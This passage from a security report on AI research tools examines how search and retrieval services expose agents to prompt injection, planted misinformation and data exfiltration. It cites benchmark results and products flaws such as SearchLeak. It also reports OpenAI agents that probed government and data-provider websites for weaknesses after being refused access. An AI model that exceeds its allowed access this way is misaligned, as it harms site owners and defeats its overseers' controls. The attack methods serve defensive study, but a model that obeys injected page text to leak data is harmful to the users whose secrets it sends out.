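| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% | not tested |

The choice of model mattered most. With one search, GPT-4.1-mini failed almost five times as often as GPT-5-mini, which the same company released four months later. More searching usually helped too, presumably because the agent found genuine pages that contradicted the fake one. But GPT-5-mini did worse with deep research than when it chose its own searches, possibly because the deep research design gives each part of the question to the simplest kind of agent.

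Users would have had trouble spotting the bad answers. When models chose their own searches, their answers averaged 92.2 out of 100 for helpfulness with the fake page and 91.4 without it, as graded by a model.

These percentages are useful for comparing models and designs, but they don't show how often research tools mislead people in practice. The agent received a fake page every time, and the researchers kept only cases in which the page had fooled Qwen3-8B in a trial run. They had to generate 883 prompt-injection cases to find 60 that met their criteria. The results do show that the fake page caused the failures, because without it only about 0.8% of answers contained the bad outcome.

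Multiplying these rates by the exposure rates from WebSec would not give a reliable overall risk, because AIR mostly looked for pages that attack a coding agent or its user's machine, while Dong and colleagues' fake pages mostly contained bad advice and false claims. A model that resists one kind of page might still accept the other.

### False evidence works better than hidden commands

In Dong and colleagues' tests of the deep research design, misinformation succeeded 57.1% of the time on average, compared with 10.5% for prompt injection. Much of the public discussion of this risk is nonetheless about prompt injection.

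Chen and colleagues examined the difference more closely with a benchmark called SearchGEO. They ran each of 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology seven times, once with clean search results and once with each of six attacks. This gave 308 cases per model, 264 of them with an attack. The attacker wanted the model to recommend a particular product or service. Across 13 models, the attacks' overall success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

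| What the attacker planted | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in the page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A hidden false statement of fact in the page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false claim in the search snippet only | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an authoritative institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

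The tests in the first two rows hid text in the same places on the same pages. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed a hidden command in 2.3% of cases but accepted a hidden false claim in 18.2%. Model companies have trained their models to refuse instructions found in web pages, but a false claim contains no instruction, and research tools are meant to use claims from web pages.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two apparently separate sources and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made little difference. This weakens the common advice to check a claim against several sources, since one person can cheaply publish three websites. Analysts would do better to check whether the three pages rest on the same data. If a trial registry, a news article and a forum post all repeat a figure from one press release, they amount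 to one source.

In the attack with the citing pages, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the attacker's product still moved noticeably towards it. A pass-or-fail score would count these answers simply as failed attacks.

A model that resists one type of deception may accept another. In the main test, only 0.8% of the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded. Chen and colleagues then asked it about add-ons for AI agents, with three fake pages praising a nonexistent add-on, and it accepted the invention in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted it. But Claude was also less useful when the search results were clean. It failed to give a useful answer to any of ten questions about add-ons for the agent software OpenClaw.

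### Whether the top result matters most

A false page presumably does more damage at the top of the results. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested false top results in four miniature webs they had generated, with thousands of articles on invented websites. They wrote 587 questions whose answers appeared in the articles, and removed questions that a strong model could answer without searching. In half of the runs, they placed one detailed, false article at the top of the first search's results.

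When the search results included a false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The older models o3, o1 and GPT-4o started lower and also fell steeply. The true articles were still available and the models could search without limit, but GPT-5 averaged only 6.61 tool calls per question, compared with 6.45 without the false article. The models also still reported high confidence in their answers. On a small sample of the questions, people scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

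Shah and Ozgur suggest that the models treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, but their experiment can't establish this because the false article always had the same rank. Chen and colleagues did vary the position, placing fake pages at the top, middle and bottom of the list for Gemini 3 Flash, and found no significant effect. Dong and colleagues found a small effect for GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time with the page in first place and 90.5% in last place. An attacker probably only needs the page to appear somewhere among the results that the model reads.

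The artificial setting may explain much of GPT-5's collapse. On the real web, a model can compare a claim with what it learned in training and may recognise a reputable journal's name, but neither was possible here. Some of the analyst's questions put the tool in a similar position. If a rival released its liver results last week, no model learned them in training, so the tool must rely entirely on search for them.

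All three groups tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Newer models did much better within some families, but not all. Gemini 3.5 Flash still failed in 25.8% of the SearchGEO attacks, so tool makers can't assume that an upgrade has solved the problem.

### What warnings and filters achieved

Dong and colleagues tested two defences on the simplest kind of agent. The first added a reminder to the model's instructions that some websites may be unreliable, which did very little. The second had GPT-4.1-mini inspect the results and remove suspicious ones before the agent read them. This cut the attacks' success rate by roughly half, although the filter caught only 44.2% of the fake pages. Most of those it caught were fairly crude, so it would probably do worse against a careful attacker.

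GPT-4.1-mini was also the model that failed most often as an agent. It could recognise many bad pages when that was its only task, but it repeated their claims when answering a question. This suggests that tool makers should screen pages in a separate step instead of relying on the answering model to detect bad ones.

A more detailed warning helped somewhat more. Chen and colleagues used guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to write a prompt telling the model to examine and compare its sources and look for injected instructions. The success rate of attacks fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Running the models inside OpenClaw's standard software made DeepSeek V4 Flash less likely to trust a page posing as an institution, but made Gemini 3 Flash considerably more likely to do so. Defences therefore need to be tested on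 each model separately.

Tool makers can also ask for more search results. Dong and colleagues found that agents were easier to mislead when they received fewer, since the fake page then made up more of the evidence. (The section on technical controls covers stronger measures, including a defence from Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) and the filters that search providers run themselves.)

### Is a malicious result the provider's fault?

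A malicious search result is usually not a security flaw in the provider's service, because the provider returned the attacker's page unaltered. But the service can still be defective if it fails to do what its buyers could reasonably expect.

In the provider's defence, an index of the web includes malicious pages because the web does. The website owner wrote the page, and the tool maker decided to let a model act on it. Hiding such pages would also hinder some customers, such as a security researcher investigating SolanaCry.

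This last point is a good argument against deleting malicious results, but not against labelling them. A provider could mark a page as known malware and let the tool maker decide what to do with it, much as search APIs already let developers choose a safe-search level.

Search providers also shape what their indexes return by choosing which pages to crawl, how to rank them and what text to extract. They can even vary the results according to who is asking. Nozzle's *Poisoned Google SERPs* accuses Google of giving different results since September 2026 to rank trackers, programs that record where websites appear in search results. Nozzle, which sells rank tracking, examined 29.9 million results pages and judged that Google had swapped results on the first or second page in 22.6% of them. Nobody has shown that this affects AI search APIs, although a provider that copies Google's results might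 have reason to check.

A stronger defence is that the provider often can't know that a result is harmful. A website can show the provider's crawler a harmless page and the research tool a malicious one, or its owner can change the page an hour after the crawler's visit. In both cases, the provider has never seen the malicious text. To remove the false claim that a rival's compound is safe for the liver, a provider would have to settle a medical question, and it might get the answer wrong and suppress a true report.

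The case for screening starts with the fact that providers selling to AI tools know a model will read the results, often with nobody watching. A person searching in a browser can notice a strange address and decide not to click. Exa, one of the eight providers in AIR's test, says that it supplies most of the largest coding-agent companies and that stale or noisy results can "poison or even derail" an agent's reasoning. It also advertises "fresh, clean results", though in context "clean" refers to relevance and formatting and is not a promise to remove malware. These statements show that Exa understands how much its customers depend on the results.

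Sometimes the provider is also the only party that can screen results. When search is built into a model, the tool maker may never receive the raw results, so it can't scan them. Even a tool maker that receives them sees only its own traffic, while a provider that learns of a malicious page from one customer can protect all its customers.

Screening would still miss a great deal, as Dong and colleagues' filter did, but that does not justify skipping it. It takes little effort to look up whether a domain is still registered or to compare an address with public lists of known malware sites. A provider that sells search for AI agents and skips these checks offers a defective service, even if nobody has broken into its systems. The provider is not at fault for a new deceptive page that is on no list, or for a plausible false claim about a drug. The tool maker has to deal with those by choosing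 a model that resists them and testing it.

AIR's 534 searches may include both avoidable and unavoidable cases, because "known-malicious" could mean that a page had been on a public list for a year or that AIR's own scanner detected it that day. If AIR published the date each page first appeared on a public list and the date each API returned it, customers could see how many of these results a routine check would have stopped.

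## Faults that arise where tool and service meet

Suppose the drug company connects its research tool to its own files so the analyst can compare the company's compound with rival compounds in one report. During a search, the tool opens a web page on which somebody has hidden an instruction to look up the company's trial plans and then open a web address with the plans added to the end. If the model follows the instruction, the retrieval service requests that address, and whoever owns it can read the trial plans in the server's log.

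A joint fault is harm that needs both the tool's design and the service's behaviour, though each may work as documented. In this case, the retrieval service fetched the addresses it received, as it is meant to, and the tool could read both files and web pages, as its maker intended. Testing either one alone would probably miss the fault, because the service has no access to the company's files and the tool doesn't send them anywhere until it reads a page with instructions to do so.

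### Three ingredients for stealing data

According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can steal private data through an AI tool only if the tool has access to that data, reads content the attacker could have written, and has some way to send information out.

A tool that searches the web reads untrusted content and sends requests, so it always has two of the three ingredients. Zenity Labs' *Sure, Let AI Browse the Internet*, from a company that secures AI agents, explains that web browsing both lets an attacker's instructions in and lets the user's data out. Connecting the drug company's files adds the third ingredient, private data. Even without those files, the tool holds some private data in the analyst's question and the conversation so far.

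A model that follows an instruction to send data can do so by fetching a web page. The web address can include extra text after the site's name, and the site's owner sees the whole address of each request. Willison notes that any web request can send data this way, including one that loads an image. A link in the answer can too, if the user clicks it.

A search query is a weaker channel for stealing text, because it goes to the search provider and the attacker normally can't read it. It can still work if the provider opens web addresses that appear in queries. In the Dragos experiment, a large American provider repeatedly visited a link it had received in one search request. If an injected instruction had put stolen text into such a link, the provider's crawler would have delivered the text to the link's owner.

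Queries can also leak private data without any attacker. The security blog Embrace The Red explains in *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* that data can leak from one connected tool to another while ChatGPT or a similar product does deep research. If the analyst's tool found in the trial plans that the company's tablet dissolves badly, it might search the web for a remedy and reveal the problem to the search provider in an ordinary-looking query.

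AI companies have known for years that attackers can steal data through web addresses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a flaw reported to OpenAI in early 2023 and dozens of similar ones across the industry since. Microsoft restricted image loading in its Bing chatbot in May 2023, and OpenAI added its first protections that December. According to Willison, companies usually fix these flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, which leaves the model as easy to trick as before.

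This kind of fix protects only the combinations of tools that a company sells. Many users now assemble their own through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. One connection might read email, another search the web and a third fetch pages. Each developer could reasonably consider its own part safe, and the user who combined them may never have heard of the problem.

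### How often models give up the secret

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models obey this kind of instruction. The researchers built an agent that could fetch web pages and search a fictional company's knowledge base, which held a secret about one project. They asked it to summarise a blog post containing an instruction in white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't see but the model would read. An attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server.

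The researchers call the agent's web tool a search tool, but it fetched pages from addresses it was given, so their results apply more directly to retrieval APIs than to search APIs.

The test used 89 attack texts in 12 versions each, for a total of 1,068 attacks on each of 28 models. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of them, followed by Mercury at 29.1%. More than half of the models leaked it in under 2% of attacks, and six, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4, never did.

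A model's size was a poor predictor of its resistance. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same family, with sizes in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Family | Smaller model | Attacks that succeeded | Larger model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 33 billion | 8.2% | 235 billion | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 | 109 billion | 14.8% | 402 billion | 10.1% |
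| Hermes 4 | 70 billion | 6.0% | 406 billion | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss | 21 billion | 1.0% | 117 billion | 0.0% |

Models from the same company tended to have similar scores. Rall and colleagues suggest that training explains much of the difference between companies, because OpenAI trains its models to give instructions from a web page less weight than instructions from the developer. This is plausible, but they did not compare models with and without such training.

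Disguising the attack mostly made it weaker. The researchers altered each text in ways such as rephrasing it, translating it into Hindi, encoding it, replacing words with emoji and inserting invisible characters. The unaltered texts worked best, succeeding in just over 12% of attempts across all models, and the heavily altered ones did worst. A disguise might still help an attacker get past a filter that looks for suspicious phrases, but the experiment had no such filter. Some of the most effective texts were based on tricks that had been public since 2023.

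These percentages may understate the risk from a determined attacker. Rall and colleagues tried each attack once, and an attack that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. An attacker can also test attack texts in private and publish only those that work. GPT-4.1 nano leaked the secret in 1.2% of attacks, but that is still about 13 leaks.

The test also made the attack easier in two ways. The researchers sent the agent straight to the malicious page, and they added no defences beyond the model's own. In practice, the page would first have to appear in the search results, and the previous section covered how often malicious pages do.

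A low score may only mean that the attacks were clumsy. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested six models with a planted secret and simulated tools that recorded what the models tried to send. The models refused ten kinds of openly worded attack. When the researchers reworded the same request to look like a routine technical requirement, such as a configuration setting, GPT-4o went from never leaking the secret to leaking it every time with the most effective wordings.

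When Rahman and Kim also removed the instruction to keep the secret confidential, the success rate of the reworded attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%. That difference could be due to chance, so the instruction had given little protection. They conclude that the models treated the attacker's text as part of their task, rather than being persuaded to break a rule. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that models which reject an obvious command may still accept a false statement. A tool maker that tests its product only with obvious commands could easily conclude that it is safe.

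### Two flaws in finished products

Researchers have found the same combination in products on sale. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the security company Radware had found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that could have let attackers take data from a user's Gmail account if the user had given the feature access to it. OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the problem on 3 September 2025, and Radware had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

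Email is a particularly risky source to connect because a mailbox supplies two of the ingredients. It holds private data, and anyone who knows the address can put text into it. An attacker who wanted the drug company's trial plans could email the analyst instead of trying to get a page to rank in search results.

In June 2026 the data security company Varonis published details of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, Microsoft's AI assistant for businesses. Copilot's search feature uses an employee's email, calendar and company files to answer questions. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how an attacker could have stolen that material by getting the employee to click one link. The link led to a real Microsoft address, so software that blocks suspicious links would probably have let it through.

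The attack needed three weaknesses.

| What the attacker needed | Component that failed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| A way to instruct the model | Copilot's search page | It passed text from the link to the model, which treated the text as an instruction |
| A way to put the stolen data into a web request | The safety step for Copilot's answers | It made unsafe code harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser had already acted on the code |
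| A way to get the request out | Copilot's list of trusted sites, combined with Bing's image search | The list allowed requests to Bing, and Bing then contacted the attacker's server to fetch a supposed image |

No web page was involved. The untrusted content was the text in the link, and the way out was a search service.

Bing's part in this shows why responsibility for joint faults is hard to assign. Its image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches the picture to analyse it, which is a normal feature. Copilot's designers allowed requests to Bing because it belongs to Microsoft, but this also let Copilot reach any server that Bing would contact. Varonis advises security teams to check their own lists of trusted sites for the same problem, since any site that fetches addresses supplied by users can be used to send data out.

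The safety step is a clearer case because it ran too late, which was a mistake in Copilot regardless of what Bing did. Varonis argues that each weakness was necessary, so fixing any one of them would have stopped this attack.

Microsoft's official notice of 4 June 2026, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, lists the flaw as fully mitigated, not exploited and requiring no action from customers. Microsoft rated it critical, although it scored 6.5 out of 10 on the standard scale. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the moderate score to the click the attack required.

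Varonis had already used the same entry route against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. Varonis's researchers were surprised that the route also worked against the business version. The Next Web also describes EchoLeak, a 2025 Copilot flaw that required no click because the instructions were in documents that Copilot processed automatically.

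Microsoft owns both Copilot and Bing, so it could repair whichever was easier. A company that buys search for its research tool from another provider doesn't have that choice. It could ask the provider to stop fetching addresses on request, but the provider could reply that other customers rely on the feature. The next section discusses who should be responsible for the harm in that case.

### Fetchers that reach private addresses

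Some faults in the connection are ordinary software mistakes that would exist without a language model. One of the most common in page-fetching software is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending a request on the attacker's behalf.

The Firecrawl flaw of December 2024 exposed addresses inside the provider's private network. When customers run a tool themselves, the same mistake exposes their network instead.

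Local Deep Research, an open-source AI research assistant that people can install on their own machines, had a server-side request forgery flaw in 2025. MITRE recorded it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as *Local Deep Research is Vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery* (2025). The developers had already written code to block dangerous addresses, but the part of the program that downloaded documents made its requests directly, without that check.

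An attacker who could submit addresses to the program might therefore have reached internal services. On a rented cloud server, the attacker could also have tried the metadata address, an internal address from which a server can often obtain its own access credentials. What the attacker could reach depended on how the user had set up the network. The record gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.3 and describes the attack as difficult. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9, and the record appeared on 23 December 2025.

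Research tools are prone to this mistake because they take addresses from many sources, including the user, search results, links inside pages and the model itself. Every new way of downloading something has to go through the same check, and in Local Deep Research one did not.

Varonis classes Bing's part in SearchLeak as request forgery too, although there the server contacted the attacker's machine instead of an internal one. A check that blocks only private addresses would stop the attack on Local Deep Research but not the one through Bing. (The section on technical controls covers restrictions that can stop both.)

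### Search keys left in public

Another ordinary mistake is publishing an API key. Programmers often store code on GitHub, a website where anyone can read public projects, and sometimes leave working keys in the code. Bots can find a key there soon after it appears.

The security company GitGuardian scans GitHub for these leaks. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 leaked keys and other secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Most of these have nothing to do with search. A more relevant figure is the 24,008 different secrets GitGuardian found in the configuration files where users list their MCP connections. Of these, 2,117 still worked when GitGuardian checked them.

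About a third of the working keys, roughly 720, were for three search and retrieval services. GitGuardian reports that 11.9% were for Firecrawl, 11.2% for Perplexity and 11% for Brave Search. The true number of exposed search keys must be higher, because this count covers only three providers, one type of file and one website.

The problem's growth rate is harder to establish. According to the full report, leaks of Brave Search keys rose by 1,255% in a year, Firecrawl keys by 796% and Perplexity keys by 657%. But in a blog post about the same research, GitGuardian gives the rise for Brave Search as 135% and does not explain the difference. The company also added 105 detectors in 2025, so part of any increase could come from better detection. It sells tools that find leaked secrets, so it has a reason to emphasise growth. The count of working keys is more useful because GitGuardian tested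 them.

Researchers with no such product to sell have also found exposed keys. TechChannel News' *Stanford study finds thousands of exposed API keys on public websites* reports that a Stanford University team scanned 10 million web pages and found nearly 2,000 working credentials. About 84% of the exposed secrets were in JavaScript, the code that a website sends to each visitor's browser. A tool maker that called its search API directly from the browser would expose its key in the same way, though the study wasn't about search services.

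GitGuardian partly blames official instructions. Set-up guides for popular MCP connections show users how to paste a key directly into the configuration file, which users then upload with the rest of their project. Users make this mistake by following the supplier's example. GitHub blocks many uploads that contain recognisable keys, but GitGuardian says that keys from newer companies are more likely to get through, and many search providers for AI tools are new.

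A stolen search key is usually less dangerous than a stolen database password. The thief can run searches at the owner's expense, perhaps read past queries, and use up the account's monthly allowance. Once the allowance is gone, the research tool would stop finding anything, and the analyst would mistake this for an outage at the search provider.

Owners are often slow to cancel leaked keys. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid when it found them in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Replacing a key can break every program that uses it, so some teams don't replace it.

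Companies that host many connections for users can lose all of those users' keys at once. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a service that lists and runs MCP connections. The flaw gave them control of more than 3,000 hosted connections and access to keys belonging to thousands of customers. If the drug company used a service like this to connect its tool to a search API, it would have one more company to check.

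### When the tool attacks the data provider

So far the customer has been the one at risk. A research tool can also harm the services from which it retrieves data.

On 23 September 2026, the AI research group Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues), a study of records from a security service that opens suspicious web addresses and reports what it finds. The study found that AI agents had been using the service to reach websites they could not access directly. The service's scanner opened the addresses for them, much as a retrieval API would. This too was a joint fault, because the limits on the agents' access did not cover a public service that would fetch pages for anyone.

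The agents seem to have been doing ordinary research. In March 2026, one that was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. In May and June, agents that had failed to get data by normal means probed three data providers for security weaknesses: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

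Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute, but not the New Mexico attempt, to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own. The agents made only a few attempts at each site, and the records show none that worked. But the records cover only one public service, so a break-in by another route could have succeeded without appearing in them.

On the day the study appeared, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, reports that an agent gained access to non-public government information. Cable and colleagues think this probably overlaps with the incident they found.

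A week later the researchers published a second set of cases, drawing mainly on a Portuguese web archive that agents had also used to fetch pages. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including one crude, failed attempt to get around the site's filters. The department told reporters that it had seen no effect on its services.

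The requests closely matched a question in a public test of AI research ability. It asks which of four US states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. An analyst could easily ask a research tool something similar. The researchers also found 13 attack attempts among 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, where the agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, but do not confidently attribute those attempts to OpenAI.

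Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports similar findings from the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security, which traced OpenAI agents to the websites of 55 organisations, including the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Most of the data the agents collected was public. Some agents also looked for exposed configuration files, tried to create accounts and sent requests through other companies' services.

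The match with a public test suggests that OpenAI was training or evaluating these agents, and Cable and colleagues think the agents may have learned the behaviour during training. None of this shows that ChatGPT probes websites when a customer asks it a question. But an agent rewarded only for finding the answer has an incentive to work around a refusal, and a research tool built on the same model might behave the same way.

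This matters to the drug company even if no attempt succeeds. A medical database that detects an attack may block the address it came from. If that address belongs to a retrieval API, every tool that uses the API could lose access to the database. The database's owner might also trace the requests to the drug company, whose analyst had only asked about side effects.

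## Who is responsible when a supplier's service fails

Suppose an intruder copies six weeks of the analyst's queries from the search provider's logs and sells them to a rival. When the drug company asks the tool maker who is responsible, the tool maker truthfully answers that the search provider left a server open. The drug company replies, also truthfully, that it had never heard of the search provider and paid the tool maker for a secure product.

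### Four questions in one word

The two companies are talking past each other, because "responsible" can refer to four different things:

- Whose defect caused the harm? The search provider's, because it left the server open.
- Who could have prevented the harm? The search provider, but perhaps also the tool maker, which could have chosen a provider that deletes its logs.
- Who must repair the damage? The search provider has to close the server, and the tool maker has to warn its customers.
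- Who must answer to the person harmed? The drug company will expect an explanation, and perhaps money, from the tool maker, because it has no agreement with the search provider.

The intruder is more to blame than either company, but the drug company may never find out who that was.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of responsibility, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies them to AI systems. A company can be responsible because it was a cause of the harm, has a role that carries duties, is liable to a legal sanction, or deserves moral blame. The paper does not list the ability to prevent harm as a separate sense, but the tool maker's best defence depends on whether it had that ability.

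Porter and colleagues suggest identifying causes with a test from legal scholarship that works well for joint faults. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. In the previous section's example, a hidden instruction on a web page led the research tool to send out the drug company's trial plans. The set of conditions included the attacker's page, the tool's access to the plans, a language model that followed the instruction, and a retrieval service that would request any address. Each was a cause because the others would not have been enough without it.

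The necessary-element test also works when either of two defects would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the tool sends every query to two search providers, and intruders steal the logs of both. Each provider could say that the secret would have got out anyway through the other. A test based only on whether the harm would have happened without the defect would clear them both. Under the necessary-element test, both are causes, because each open server was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient on its own to expose the secret. The test does not rank causes, though, so it can't show who should pay or how much.

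*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The drug company can correct a false sentence in a report, but it can't undo a leak that reveals its plans to a rival. After a leak it can mostly hope for compensation, and the value of a lost secret is hard to prove. Prevention therefore matters more for leaked queries than for most bad reports.

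### The tool maker's defence

A tool maker that wants to decline responsibility could argue as follows:

1. The flaw was in the search provider's system, which the tool maker can't inspect or fix.
2. A company can't prevent harm from a flaw that it can't inspect or fix.
3. A company answers only for harm that it could have prevented.
4. So the tool maker doesn't answer for this harm.

AI companies apparently reason in a similar way. Security Boulevard's opinion piece *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* says that when the writer's company reported flaws in several AI products, almost all the vendors replied that the flaws were not their problem. They accepted responsibility for the security of the model, but treated prompt injection, website flaws and browser security as outside their scope. The piece names no vendor, so readers can't check how fairly it summarises the replies.

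The first premise is partly true, since a tool maker normally can't inspect a search provider's data centre or code. But Dragos couldn't inspect the model hosts it tested either, and it still exposed break-ins by planting secrets, which even a small tool maker could do.

The second premise is the weakest, because the tool maker can prevent harm from a flaw without fixing it. The tool maker chose the provider, or at least chose a model that came with one. It also decides what data goes into the queries and what actions the results can trigger. If the tool had left the analyst's remembered facts out of its queries, the stolen logs would have revealed less. If it had been unable to open new web addresses after reading private files, the hidden instruction would have had no effect.

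The tool maker could reply that it has less choice than it seems. A start-up usually has to accept a large provider's standard terms, and there are few large web indexes. Developers who lost the Bing Search APIs had little time to leave and faced a more expensive replacement. Switching providers would not keep out malicious pages either, as AIR's benchmark showed. And if the tool maker uses Claude's built-in search on Google's cloud, Anthropic selects the search provider.

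A tool maker with no bargaining power has a good excuse for using a mediocre provider when there was nothing better, but a poor one for mishandling what it controls itself. It can remove personal details from queries and restrict what its own software does with a web page without any supplier's agreement. It can also tell its customers which provider it uses and which promises it failed to get, so that a drug company, for example, could keep its most secret projects out of the tool.

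The third premise is doubtful too. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible for something it did not help to cause. Employers are often responsible for their employees' actions in this way. Porter and colleagues disagree, and consider helping to cause something necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability. The disagreement makes little difference in the case of the stolen queries, because the tool maker sent them to the provider and so helped cause the leak, even if it did nothing wrong.

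The defence sometimes works against a charge of carelessness. If the tool maker picked a provider with a good record, sent it as little data as possible and switched on every privacy setting, the tool maker is not to blame when an intruder breaks into the provider's systems. But the drug company could accept all of that and still think the tool maker owes it an answer.

### The view that the tool maker answers for everything

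The drug company's argument might run like this:

1. The customer chose the tool maker, and had no say in who its suppliers were.
2. A company that assembles a product and profits from it answers for all the parts, whoever made them.
3. So the tool maker answers for whatever the search provider does.

People accept this kind of responsibility in other fields. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on board. Someone who buys a car with faulty brakes complains to the car maker without first finding out who supplied the brake pads.

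Making each company answer to its own customer for everything further up the supply chain is also practical, because nobody then has to pursue a company they can't identify. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the standing instructions that companies give to language models, discusses the "accountability horizon", the limit on how far each company can see along its own supply chain. The drug company can see the tool maker, and the tool maker can see the search provider, but perhaps not the upstream engine that supplies the results.

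Model companies sometimes use the same reasoning to put responsibility on someone else. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security managers, states that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". The drug company's security manager could reasonably take that to mean the drug company. The guide adds that if a provider runs the agent's platform, responsibility for the service's security often shifts to that provider, while the customer decides who may use the agent, which data it can reach and what it may do without approval. This division suits OpenAI, which sells agents to the companies it advises, but it is mostly sensible because only the drug company knows which of its files are secret.

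*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises rules that expect the organisation using an AI system to manage all its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know about a risk confidential, or may not know that they created one. Some risks arise only when several suppliers' products interact. The paper argues that in such cases it is "doctrinally incoherent" to assign all responsibility to one organisation in the supply chain.

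The arrangement could also give the search provider less reason to delete its logs, because the tool maker would always pay if they leaked. The tool maker could try to recover the money from the provider, but a ten-person start-up may find it hard to recover anything from a large search company. Hopkins and colleagues argue that the remedy a party gets depends partly on its power and its position in the supply chain. If the start-up can't recover its losses and goes bankrupt, the drug company gets no compensation.

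I think the drug company is right that it should be able to turn to the tool maker first. A customer needs one company that will explain what happened, and the tool maker is the only one it knows. But I think it would be wrong to conclude that the tool maker should do all the prevention and repair, because the search provider still has to secure its own logs.

This also leaves a gap for free software. Volunteers who publish a research assistant, such as Local Deep Research, have no paying customers and make no profit. If the drug company itself installs the software and signs up with a search provider, it has taken on most of the tool maker's role.

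### Giving the duty to whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply

Under both arguments, one company is responsible. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested a different starting point for accident law, arguing that the cost of an accident should fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it.

Take a check that compares search results with public lists of malware sites. Say it would cost a search provider $100,000 a year, and the provider has 300 tool makers as customers. If each tool maker had to run its own check for $5,000, the same protection would cost $1.5 million. Suppose the check prevents 20 incidents a year that would each have cost $10,000, or $200,000 in all. It is then worth doing if the provider does it, and a waste of money if the tool makers all do it separately. (I made up these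 figures, and real ones would vary a lot between providers.)

In principle, the companies could arrange this without an imposed duty. Each tool maker would need to pay the provider only about $330 a year. But each has a reason to wait for the others to pay, and none can easily verify that the check is running. The users who would suffer from the malware take no part in the negotiation. A duty on the provider avoids these problems.

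The principle applies to each precaution separately, so several companies can have duties that bear on the same incident.

| Precaution | Who can probably take it most cheaply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting query logs promptly | Search provider | It controls the logs |
| Keeping remembered facts out of queries | Tool maker | Its software forms the queries |
| Marking known malware sites | Search provider | One check protects all its customers |
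| Blocking new web addresses once the tool has read private files | Tool maker | It can track what the tool has read |
| Keeping the most secret files disconnected | Customer | It knows which files are secret |
| Vetting the search provider | Whoever selected it | That company can ask questions and walk away |

The last row covers the provider that neither the drug company nor the tool maker chose. If Anthropic selects the search provider for Claude, Anthropic can vet it once for everyone who uses Claude's search. Thousands of tool makers would each have to spend more on vetting and would still learn less, because they have no contract with that provider.

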